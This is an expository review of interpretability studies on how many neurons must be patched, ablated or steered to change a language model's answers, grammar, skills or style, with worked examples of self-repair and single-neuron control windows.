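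The margin fell gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons. In all three models, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects (78% for Qwen, 80% for Llama and 83% for Gemma). This rule explained 84% to 90% of the variance in the median question.

Yavuz also looked for pairs of neurons whose joint effect differed strongly from the sum of their separate effects, and found 22 among 2,112 pairs. But a pair counted only if the difference exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the measurement noise, a threshold that reached 1.5 logits in the noisiest model. Weaker interactions could be common but uncounted, and they may partly explain why joint effects fall short of the sum.

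### Why different sets can flip the same answer

For 17 of the 28 flipped questions, Yavuz found two sets of neurons that each flipped the answer and had no neuron in common. This can happen when many neurons each contribute a little and the margin is small, so it does not show that the model stores the answer twice.

Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1 logit, and their effects add up. With a margin of 2.5 logits, any three of them flip the answer. There are 20 such sets, and for each one, the other three neurons also flip the answer. If the model is more confident, with a margin of 3.5 logits, a flip takes four neurons, and any two sets of four share at least two. So whether two non-overlapping sets can each flip the answer depends on the margin, even when the neurons and their effects stay the same.

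The experiments show a similar relation with confidence. Of the flipped questions, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 logits had flipping sets with no shared neuron, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results. The questions with small margins may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to confidence. Among the seven questions that all three models could answer, Qwen had separate flipping sets for only one, compared with four for Llama and five for Gemma. Qwen also had the largest margins on these questions.

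Yavuz identified these separate sets from the margin alone and did not check what text the model generates with each. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz did check the generated text for four sets of four neurons. All four sets produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

More than one circuit can also produce the same behaviour. Yavuz cites work by Méloux and colleagues on small networks trained on toy tasks, where several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. The 2026 paper *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which Yavuz also cites, found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. Four neurons that flip an answer may therefore be only one of several sets that do, and a researcher would need to look for others before calling them "the" neurons for that answer.

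### A group that passed the random-neuron test

A common check is to compare the chosen neurons with random ones, and Goodfire's 18 neurons passed it. Yavuz's experiment with two-option questions about capitals shows that this check can establish little. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 neurons chosen for the size of their effect cut the correct option's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

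Zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed the margin, so the chosen group passed the usual check. The effect of zeroing a subset of the group was almost exactly the sum of its members' separate effects, and subsets that did more damage on one wording of a question also did more damage on another. Zeroing the whole group still lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions not used to choose the neurons.

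The typical activation of these neurons had a size of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only about 0.12. Without the values from other questions, someone could easily have concluded that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

The earlier results suggested this. Neuron 692 of layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. A neuron that carries information about France shouldn't be equally important for a question about Sweden. A strong effect on new questions is good evidence that a group does something general, and therefore evidence against a claim that the group is specific to one fact.

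The random-neuron test checks whether changing any 12 neurons would have the same effect. To find out whether the effect depends on what the chosen neurons represent, a researcher also needs a content-matched control, which changes the same neurons but gives them values from another prompt of the same kind. If the behaviour persists, the neurons' ordinary values on that kind of prompt are enough, whichever question they come from.

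In this experiment, zeroing all 12 neurons left about three quarters of the margin. Yavuz first planned to count a subset as effective if zeroing it removed half the margin. None of the 4,096 subsets met that threshold, so Yavuz switched to thresholds based on the full group's effect. With those thresholds, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets, but none would have changed an answer.

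### Content-matched controls for the two-hop questions

Patching the groups from the two-hop experiment with activations from the matching source prompt lowered the margin by a median of 152% of its original size in Qwen, 189% in Llama and 182% in Gemma. A drop of more than 100% flips the answer. When Yavuz used activations from a different two-hop question instead, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%.

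Roughly half the effect therefore didn't require information about the right bridge. Giving the neurons unsuitable values was enough to remove most of the correct answer's lead. The comparison isn't exact, because the matching source was a simple question about the bridge and the other source was a full two-hop question. Results also varied widely between questions. Still, the whole shift from "Scar" to "Simba" shouldn't be attributed to inserting Simba.

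To test whether the groups were specific to their questions, Yavuz also patched each group into the other questions, using activations from those questions' own source prompts. The median drop was 18% of the margin in Qwen, 9% in Llama and 11% in Gemma, far below the effect on the original question. Rewording the original question hardly changed which subsets worked best. The neurons therefore have some connection to their own question, unlike the group in the capital experiment.

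Weak transfer to ten or so other questions doesn't show that we know everything a neuron does, because those questions are only a small sample of what it might do. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that, with Cammarata's approach, researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture.

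The random control is also limited because Yavuz drew only one random group per question. None of those 32 groups flipped an answer, so flips by chance must be uncommon, but one draw per question isn't enough to measure how far the chosen neurons outperform the best of many random groups.

### Five neurons in Gemma 2

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post about Google's Gemma-2-2B, describes a similar experiment with more kinds of control. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model's logit for "Austin" was about 6.1 higher than its logit for "Sacramento". The source prompt replaced Dallas with San Francisco. As in Yavuz's study, the experiment ranked neurons by their difference in activation multiplied by a gradient, then added those differences to the chosen neurons at the last token. Adding the full difference is the same as patching.

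Patching as few as five neurons, all in the last eight of the model's 26 layers, made it prefer "Sacramento". Patching in the first nine layers had a negligible effect, and patching in the middle layers changed the margin but not the preferred answer. Patching in the late layers can bypass the step from city to state, because the San Francisco activations there already contain its result.

The answer flipped in 9 of 12 runs. These runs used different settings on the same pair of prompts, so the 75% success rate does not measure how many facts one could change this way. The post also compared the intervention with several altered versions of it.

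| Control | What the researcher changes | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | Which neurons receive the intervention | Close to zero |
| Shuffled differences | Which difference each neuron receives | Close to zero |
| Reversed sign | Subtracts the differences instead of adding them | Opposite direction in all 12 runs |
| Wrong position | Intervenes at a different token | Weaker |
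| Wrong source | Takes the activations from a different prompt | Moderately weaker |

The reversed-sign control is useful because general damage to the model would probably make "Austin" less likely whether the differences were added or subtracted. In these runs, adding them favoured "Sacramento" and subtracting them favoured "Austin", so the direction of the change mattered. The position control tests whether the same changes would work anywhere in the prompt. Some of the effect remained with the wrong source, and the post suggests that the neurons partly carry the general relation between a city and its state's capital. Yavuz's result with the wrong two-hop question is consistent with this, although simple disruption could explain either result.

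Five is an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, because the neurons came from a ranking and not from a test of every subset. The controls make it believable that these neurons influence this answer, but a result from one model and one pair of cities doesn't show that five is typical. The project took about 20 hours, as part of an application to a research programme, and the post describes its results as highly experimental.

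The post also reports that one intervention raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 without changing the answer. Its summary attributes the increase to a single neuron, but the body describes an intervention on several neurons at several positions, so the increase is not good evidence for what one neuron can do.

When the post's author patched a few neurons, the effects predicted from the ranking were close to the measured ones, but the predictions were too high for larger groups. Adding up estimated effects until they exceed the margin will therefore tend to select too few neurons. Confirming that the answer changes requires patching all the selected neurons together.

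### Self-repair

It can take more neurons to change an answer by removing them than by patching them, because the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. Backup attention heads are one example of this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described another, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for ablated ones.

Suppose a neuron helps to produce "Austin", and some later neurons also promote "Austin", but less strongly when the residual stream already points strongly towards it. Zeroing the first neuron removes its contribution, and the later neurons then contribute more. They compute the same function as before on a different input, so the model doesn't have to detect damage for this to happen.

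Suppose the margin is 6 logits, and two neurons contribute 3.5 each. Without compensation, zeroing both would lower the margin by 7 and flip the answer. If later layers make up for 70% of the loss, as in the backup-head measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the margin falls by only 2.1, to 3.9, and the answer stays the same. The researcher then has to remove some of the later neurons too, which raises the count above two.

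Self-repair also distorts any ranking based on ablating one neuron at a time. To detect it, a researcher can ablate the neuron again while holding the later layers at their original activations. If the damage is much greater, those layers were compensating. Both methods give valid counts. Holding the later layers fixed shows what the neuron contributed on the original run, while letting them respond shows what the model can do without it.

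Redundancy can also raise the count without any compensation if several routes to an answer are active from the start. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a large count did not make them impossible to interpret.

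Patching may avoid some of this resistance, since it raises the alternative's logit more. In Qwen3-1.7B, patching made the generated answer begin with the bridge on 9 of Yavuz's 11 questions. Zeroing a group of 12 neurons chosen for that purpose did so on 6, and on three others the model still answered correctly. Asked for the birth country of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, the model with zeroed neurons answered "France", which is neither the bridge nor the right answer. Yavuz didn't measure how much of the difference came from self-repair, and the two methods used separately chosen groups.

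If two neurons back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Yavuz found joint effects slightly smaller than the sum in the patched groups and almost equal to it in the capital experiment, showing little sign of backups within those groups. But half of each group came from the neurons with the largest effects when altered alone, and a neuron with a good backup is unlikely to have such a large effect.

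## How the number grows from one answer to a whole skill

Patching eight or fewer neurons was enough for every answer that Yavuz managed to flip. Grammatical rules and skills such as arithmetic generally involve more neurons, as one would expect given that a rule covers many sentences and a skill covers many kinds of problem. The count also depends on whether the researcher wants to redirect a behaviour, start it or destroy it.

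Early estimates for grammar were much higher, as percentages, than recent ones. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) gave 1–5% of units as an example of a sparse intervention. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues found that effects on subject-verb agreement peaked at about 5–20% of neurons. De Cao and colleagues' own experiment needed far fewer units. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, they replaced about 5 of the 1,300 hidden units (0.4%) at the subject of the sentence, which flipped the number of the verb in 88.8% of cases. The more recent agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B has 200 neurons, which is more than 5 but only 0.04% of the total. Much of the fall in the percentage is due to the model's far larger size.

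### Number agreement in Pythia-1b

An even smaller share is enough in Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model with 131,072 neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that 18 neurons (0.014%) and one attention head carry the main channel for number agreement. They searched for the circuit using sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", where the verb must agree with "guard", and paired each with one whose subject differed in number.

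They graded the circuit with two scores. Let m be the model's average margin between the right and wrong verb forms. Then

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{m-m_{\text{ablated}}}{m},\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{m-m_{\text{patched}}}{m-m_{\text{partner}}}.$$

Here m_ablated is the margin after mean ablation of the circuit, m_patched is the margin after patching the circuit with its activations on the partner sentence, and m_partner is the margin between the same two verb forms with the partner sentence as input. The original margin was 3.48 and the partner margin was −3.48. Ablation lowered the margin to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. Patching lowered it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

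When Yao and colleagues intervened on the same head and all 114,688 neurons in the 14 layers that the circuit draws on, the scores rose only to 83% and 88%. They left out the first layer, because ablating its MLP block did widespread damage, and neurons at the preposition, some of which carry information about grammatical number. The 18 neurons are therefore the core of one route through the model, and other parts also contribute to agreement.

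The circuit began as 21 candidate neurons. Most came from a RelP ranking, and Yao and colleagues added a few by hand because those neurons wrote strongly along a direction that represented number. In each of three rounds, they measured both scores with each neuron removed in turn, then dropped the neuron that mattered least. This procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, and the researchers say it involved several judgment calls.

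Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject. They are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns. The attention head carries the information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons act. Three of these promote the right verb form and five work against it. Ablating those five raised the margin by about 25%, so a researcher who wanted only to weaken agreement would not ablate them. Yao and colleagues included them in the 18 to describe the mechanism.

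Much of the circuit's effect passes through the head. Ablating the head alone gave a score of 67%, and patching it alone gave 68%. Adding all 18 neurons raised these scores by 11 and 15 points. A single direction in the head's output of 256 numbers accounted for essentially the whole effect, so one could describe most of this channel as 18 neurons and a head, one head, or one direction.

The same 18 neurons worked on many sentences that had played no part in choosing them:

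| Test | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence type | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. It fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end may be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun phrase. Covering the adverb case might therefore take additional neurons, whereas new nouns and verbs did not.

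### How the circuit became sparser during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in training. Yao and colleagues used them to track how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to score at least 50% on both measures without the head. They tested powers of two and interpolated between them, so the values are approximate.

| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Share of all neurons |
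|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 0.42% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 0.06% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 0.03% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 0.03% |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | 0.02% |

The model already handled 99% of the test pairs correctly at step 2,000 and 95% at the end, so its behaviour barely changed while the number of neurons fell to about an eighteenth. The main route also moved from two heads in the last layer to a different head two layers earlier.

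The table covers only the subject position, and neurons at later positions gained influence during training. Some of the fall could therefore reflect influence shifting to later positions. A separate comparison suggests that the circuit became more concentrated overall. Yao and colleagues measured how much the necessity and sufficiency scores rose when they added 1,024 neurons from all relevant positions to the main heads. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons accounted for 12% of the rise in necessity and 18% of the rise in sufficiency. By the end of training, they accounted for 52% and 65%.

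Chance differences between training runs also affect the count. Yao and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, which has 98,304 neurons. At step 2,000, the intervention needed between 345 and 766 neurons at the subject, depending on the run. By the end of training, it needed between 6 and 58 (0.006% to 0.06%) in eight of the runs, and 30 and 255 in the other two, which had sudden setbacks during training. Even without such setbacks, the count for the same rule can differ almost tenfold between models with the same architecture. If a researcher trained two architectures only once each, a difference of that size would be weak evidence that the architecture caused it.

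### Starting a task with 64 units or fewer

A model may fail at a task it is able to do because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. For example, a prompt with only the word "Ecuador" in a question-and-answer format doesn't show that the answer should be the capital. Adding ten worked examples usually makes the task clear. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) replaced those examples with a small intervention and tested this on 12 tasks, including translating into French and picking the fruit from a list of words.

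Ernst and colleagues call their units neurons, but the units are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs. Each head produces 128 or 256 numbers before the model projects them into the residual stream, and each number is one candidate. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), chooses among the candidates in every layer at once:

1. It computes each unit's average activation at the last token, with and without the ten examples, and takes the difference.
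2. It multiplies this difference by a gradient, modified in much the same way as in RelP, to estimate how much the change would help the correct answer.
3. It selects the *n* units with the largest estimates.
4. It adds the changes to the model, computes the gradients again with those changes in place, and adjusts both the choice of units and the size of each push. It repeats this for up to 50 steps, always with at most *n* units, and restarts from several different points.

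The fourth step makes a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate units | 86,016 | 147,456 | 69,632 |
| 64 units as a share of candidates | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| No intervention | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 64 units, without the fourth step | 66% | 53% | 72% |
| 64 units, full method | 89% | 87% | 86% |
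| 2,560 to 4,096 units, full method | 90% | 89% | 89% |

Using at least 40 times as many units added only one to three percentage points. On the six tasks whose answers do appear in the prompt, 64 units gave average accuracies of 96% to 98%. Many tasks needed only 4 to 32 units. Ernst and colleagues also restricted the intervention to a single layer, which worked well with 64 or more units. Smaller sets worked clearly better when spread across layers.

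The fourth step helps partly because the units' effects are nonlinear. Ernst and colleagues varied how strongly they pushed individual units from the 16 with the highest estimated effects on French translation in Llama 3.2. Some lowered the logit of the correct word, although the ranking predicted an increase. For others, doubling the push did not double the effect. When the researchers altered two units in different layers, the best result sometimes required pushing the two by different amounts. They showed this for one task in one model, but the gain from the fourth step appears in all three.

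Changes to different units can interact. Suppose an early unit has the value 3, two later units copy it, and the model multiplies the copies to get 9. Adding 1 to the early unit makes both copies 4, so the result rises by 7, to 16. Adding 1 to just one copy gives 4 × 3 = 12, a rise of 3. Making both changes gives 5 × 4 = 20, a rise of 11, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate rises. Ranking the changes by their separate effects misses this extra 1, but recomputing the gradient after the first change includes it.

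Yavuz found joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but patched MLP neurons, whereas DSI scales head coordinates freely, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that researchers can't tell in advance whether a larger set will have more or less effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

Broader control took more units. Ernst and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers to ordinary requests, with separate ratings for the concept, fluency and whether the answer followed the instruction. Performance held up with 1,024 units, about 1.9% of the head coordinates in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.6% in the 9-billion-parameter model, but declined with smaller sets. In the larger model, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the 256-unit sets for 150 successfully steered concepts. Those units probably do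 something general for steering text, so adding up the counts for different concepts would count them many times.

The 64 units make a model name capitals but do not contain the capitals themselves, so the model still has to recall Quito from Ecuador by its usual means. DSI therefore measures how many units are needed to select a skill, which could be far fewer than the number that carry it out.

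### Damaging a whole domain of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, intervened on much larger sets of MLP neurons. They used 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the neurons by attribution patching. They then ran the model on a problem from a different task and replaced the top neurons' activations with those from a version of that problem with a different answer. For example, they might pick the neurons that ranked highest for addition and patch them while the model predicts the output of a Python program.

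In Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 1.77 million neurons, they varied the number of patched neurons a hundredfold.

| Share patched | Neurons | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 17,695 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 88,474 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The first 885 neurons accounted for a 15-point drop, and the last 71,000 or so for another 14. The damage per neuron therefore falls steadily as the set grows, and no row marks a point at which the skill disappears. Larger sets are also less specific. With 885 neurons, the loss within the domain was about 13 times the loss elsewhere, but with 88,474 it was less than three times. A researcher who reports how many neurons a skill "needs" has to state how much damage counts as losing the skill and how much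 damage to other skills is acceptable.

The averages combine domains with very different losses. At 0.1%, the loss was 32.9 points in formal reasoning but only 5.6 in social reasoning. The test measures how much one task's neurons matter for another task, so a domain whose tasks have little in common will show small losses even if each task depends on its own small set of neurons. The smaller loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that social reasoning uses more neurons.

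The more neurons prompts share, the more slowly the count grows with breadth. If each of 100 prompts depends on ten neurons, the total is ten when all the prompts use the same neurons and 1,000 when no two prompts share any. In Qwen2.5-32B, the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.4%, measured as the number they shared divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets. Two sets of 1,769 with that overlap share about 390 neurons, so the second task adds nearly 1,400. Agreement in Pythia-1b is close to complete sharing, since the same 18 neurons handled new nouns, new verbs and several sentence structures.

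The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of neurons. In Pythia-1b, 0.1% is 131 neurons, compared with about 459 in Llama 3 8B, 1,769 in Qwen2.5-32B and 2,523 in Mistral Large, the biggest model that Han and colleagues tested. Across their six models, patching 0.1% of neurons lowered scores within the domain by 18 to 26 points, with no clear trend by size. The number of patched neurons varied only twofold across these models, which is too little to tell whether the share or the number matters more.

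### Breadth and the type of test

Three of these studies patched MLP neurons with values from a prompt with a different answer, so they are the best matched for comparing narrow and broad behaviours.

| Behaviour | Model | Units patched | Share of neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-step question | Llama-3.2-1B | 1 to 8 neurons | 0.001% to 0.006% | The answer flips |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia-1b | 18 neurons and one head | 0.014% | The average margin reverses |
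| Other tasks in the same domain | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,769 neurons | 0.1% | Accuracy falls by 18 points |

The first two models have the same number of neurons, so model size doesn't explain the difference between those rows. The third row is harder to compare because Qwen2.5-32B is much larger, and because 1,769 is a cut-off that Han and colleagues chose, not the smallest set with some effect. They did not test fewer than 885 neurons in that model, and a few dozen might already do noticeable damage.

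The type of intervention can matter as much as the behaviour being tested. When Han and colleagues patched 0.1% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 18.3 points, averaged over the four domains. Setting the same neurons to their average values lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 5.0. They point out that patching misleads the model by inserting information that favours a wrong answer. Most of the 18-point loss therefore doesn't show that the model needs these neurons to do the task.

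The same difference appears in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, where mean ablation only weakened the model's average preference for the right verb, while patching reversed it.

Starting a task is also a different kind of intervention, because the researcher can tune the change to each unit and the model already has the knowledge it needs. French translation was started with 64 head coordinates and formal reasoning was damaged with 1,769 neurons, but these counts don't show which skill involves more of a model. Comparing them would require the same model, the same kind of unit and the same test for both skills.

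## When one neuron is enough, and how hard it must be pushed

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found no behaviour that a single neuron could change in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 had labelled the model's neurons with short descriptions such as "days of the week". Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts like "The capital of Canada is" and replaced neurons' activations with their values on a matching prompt, to see whether the answer changed accordingly. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly did no better than random ones. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, which was still hundreds of neurons.

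Huang and colleagues set neurons only to values that those neurons take on other prompts of the same kind, which limits how far any one neuron can move. They also chose neurons by what they respond to rather than by how much they affect the answer. Yavuz patched neurons under the same limit but chose them by their effect, and a single neuron was enough for 8 of the 28 answers that flipped. Rescaling the capital neuron that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also switched most answers from the capital to the state, even though the factors ranged only from 0 to 2, so the change was never larger than the original activation.

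### Turning one neuron up or down

Steering removes the limit on size, because the researcher can add any number to the activation. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, used it to make a chat character more guarded. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran Qwen3.5-4B on all 16 replies, and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two styles. They chose neuron 7515 of layer 9, one of about 295,000 in the model, and added a constant to its activation at every token. Three language models then rated how distant each reply sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not told which replies came from the altered model.

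| Intervention | Average distance rating, across the three raters |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Random neurons in the same layer, dose 0.3 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.1 to 3.3 |

A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer. A negative dose made the character warmer, and switching the sign between messages usually changed the mood within a conversation. The experiment was small, with 27 replies per row for each chosen neuron and dose. In a blind comparison with a random neuron, a human reviewer judged the two replies in many pairs to be about equally distant.

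The push affected more than tone. The unaltered character answered 9 times 6 correctly in all three trials. At a dose of 0.3 it answered correctly in one, and in some trials it replied "Who cares about math". Chawla and Dhiman had also tried four single-neuron interventions from a public catalogue, and none produced the intended style. One inserted words such as "partner", and another made the text repetitive and incoherent.

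In a more thorough study, *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that shift investment advice in five models. They gave each model equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies, asked whether to buy or sell, and scored the model from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Subtracting 11.44 from one neuron's activation moved Qwen3-8B's score from 0.575 to −0.01 and changed 30% of its decisions. In all five models, the score moved steadily in one direction as the push grew, and four of them could be moved nearly all the way from "always sell" to "always buy".

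This behaviour is probably easy to change because balanced news gives little reason to prefer either answer. The amount needed also depended on the task. When Qwen3-8B had to search earnings calls for evidence before deciding, Park and colleagues had to subtract 34.42 from the same neuron to make the model neutral, three times as much as before.

### The control window

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) proposes a general account of how hard a neuron must be pushed. A neuron writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, **v**. Pushing its activation by *t*, the dose, changes the residual stream from **r** to **r** + *t***v**. Later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, which removes its length and keeps its direction. On this account, the push matters because it turns the residual stream towards **v**.

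Let θ be the angle between the new residual stream and **v**. Before the push, the two are usually almost at right angles. The old residual stream and the added vector then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so

$$B=\frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|},\qquad g=\frac{t}{B},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

The budget B is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the residual stream, and g is the applied dose divided by B. As g grows, cos θ rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly.

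Liu places two thresholds on this scale. The trigger is the value of cos θ at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the value at which the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. A single neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if the trigger is below the ceiling. The range between them is the control window. Liu finds the ceiling by measuring the collapse coefficient m\*, the value of g at collapse, and substituting it into the formula for cos θ.

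For example, suppose the residual stream has length 100 and **v** has length 2, so B = 50. Suppose the trigger is 0.3 and the collapse coefficient is 1.5.

| Dose *t* | g | cos θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | The behaviour stays the same |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | The behaviour changes |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | The behaviour has changed and the text is still coherent |
| 75 | 1.5 | 0.83 | The text collapses |

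The neuron in the example works at any push between about 16 and 75, so a push of 40 is well within range. The same push brings a neuron with a budget of 20 to g = 2, which wrecks the text, and a neuron with a budget of 200 to only g = 0.2, which appears to do nothing. Either neuron might have controlled the behaviour at a suitable push. Comparing neurons at one fixed push can therefore give the wrong answer about which of them matter.

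The collapse coefficient averaged between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven of the eight models that Liu tested, but only 0.31 in Google's Gemma-3-4B. In the example, a coefficient of 0.31 would lower the ceiling to about 0.30. The model would then collapse at a dose of 15.5, before reaching the trigger at 15.7, although the gap between these doses is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. The gap is much larger for a behaviour with a higher trigger. One neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", with a trigger of about 0.6. In the example, that behaviour would need a dose of 38, well above the 15.5 that causes collapse.

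Gemma seems fragile because nearly all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension, so a push that is small compared with the total can be large compared with the rest of the stream. Gemma also normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits what one neuron can contribute. In Liu's tests on Gemma, raising or lowering a neuron's activation never took cos θ above 0.19, although adding **v** directly to the residual stream took it to about 0.9.

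That limit doesn't rule out single-neuron control in every Gemma model. Yavuz flipped three answers in Gemma-3-1B by patching one neuron, and Park and colleagues used one neuron to move Gemma-4-12B across nearly the whole range of buy and sell scores. When a model scores two answers almost equally, a very small turn may be enough to switch its answer. These results are still evidence against Liu's broader statement that Gemma's normalisation keeps a neuron's effect below any trigger threshold.

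### Switching language and arithmetic

The clearest examples of a control window involve behaviours that a simple program can check. In Qwen3-4B, Liu found a neuron in layer 25 that switches output from English to Chinese. Its trigger is about 0.32 and its ceiling is 0.84. With a suitable push, the model wrote Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English.

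In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing one neuron in layer 19 makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. Given a prompt such as "3+4=", the model adds correctly at low doses and starts to give the product at a cos θ of about 0.3. The text begins to break down at about 0.75. Liu also pushed ten random neurons from each of the two layers, using matched budgets. None of them caused either switch, and the model kept writing fluent English or adding correctly, so a large push alone doesn't explain the effects.

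The measured trigger depends on how much of the output the researcher reads. Well inside its window, the language neuron changes the first generated token. Near the lower edge, the change can come later. It took 96 tokens at a cos θ of 0.20 but was immediate at 0.28. Someone who read only the first few words would therefore report a higher trigger than someone who read a whole paragraph. Pushing the arithmetic neuron never made the model produce the product within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses. Within that neuron's window, the switch typically appeared at the eighth token, so a test of only the next token would have missed it.

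After Liu stopped pushing, the model's arithmetic usually returned to normal, but it usually kept writing in Chinese. The neuron was no longer causing the Chinese by then. When given a reply that already began in Chinese, the unaltered model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. Part of a steering effect can come from the text the model has already written.

### How well the account predicts collapse and control

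Liu acknowledges that the rule about triggers and ceilings is close to a definition of coherent control. It becomes a prediction only if a researcher can estimate the thresholds before pushing the neuron. The formula for cos θ matched measurements in six models to two decimal places, but this match mainly confirms that **r** and **v** are nearly at right angles. The match doesn't show that the behaviour will change at a particular value.

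The main test used 15 neurons from five models that were not used to develop the account. All were candidates for influencing whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the test doesn't directly cover language or arithmetic. Liu recorded predictions of each neuron's ceiling and whether its window would be open, then pushed the neurons and scored the results blind.

The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. The yes-or-no predictions were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, but guessing that every window was open would have been right for 10, so Liu treats the ceiling errors as the main result.

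Even those errors correspond to proportionally larger errors in dose, because cos θ changes slowly with dose near the ceiling. With a budget of 50, a predicted ceiling of 0.83 means collapse at a dose of about 75, but if the true ceiling is 0.14 lower, the text collapses at about 48. The collapse coefficient also varied between neurons of the same model, typically by about 30% of its average in the Qwen and Llama models.

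The trigger is harder to predict than the ceiling. Liu estimates it from the type of behaviour and the neuron's depth, and an attempt to predict it from the effects of small pushes failed. Two neurons in the final layers of Qwen models had no effect at any dose that kept the text coherent, probably because too few layers remained to pass the change on. Under criteria fixed in advance, these neurons didn't count against the rule because they had no trigger to compare with the ceiling. Excluding them is defensible, but it removes some cases in which the rule could have failed.

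The account comes from a single author, and nobody appears to have replicated it independently yet. Chawla and Dhiman's experiment is a partial check, because they measured dose as a share of the residual stream's length, which is essentially g. They also found a useful range of doses beyond which the text got worse, but the decline began at much lower doses. At a dose of 0.5, pushing their chosen neuron made replies vaguer and less coherent, and pushing a random neuron by −0.5 made the text collapse. Liu's average collapse coefficient for the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, is 1.65.

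The difference may come partly from how the studies judged coherence. For English text, Liu measured the share of word pairs that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself, so a fluent reply that avoids the question would pass. Chawla and Dhiman's raters judged whether a reply was fluent and on topic. The range of doses that gives useful replies is probably narrower than the range that avoids repetition. The studies also used different text to measure the residual stream's typical length.

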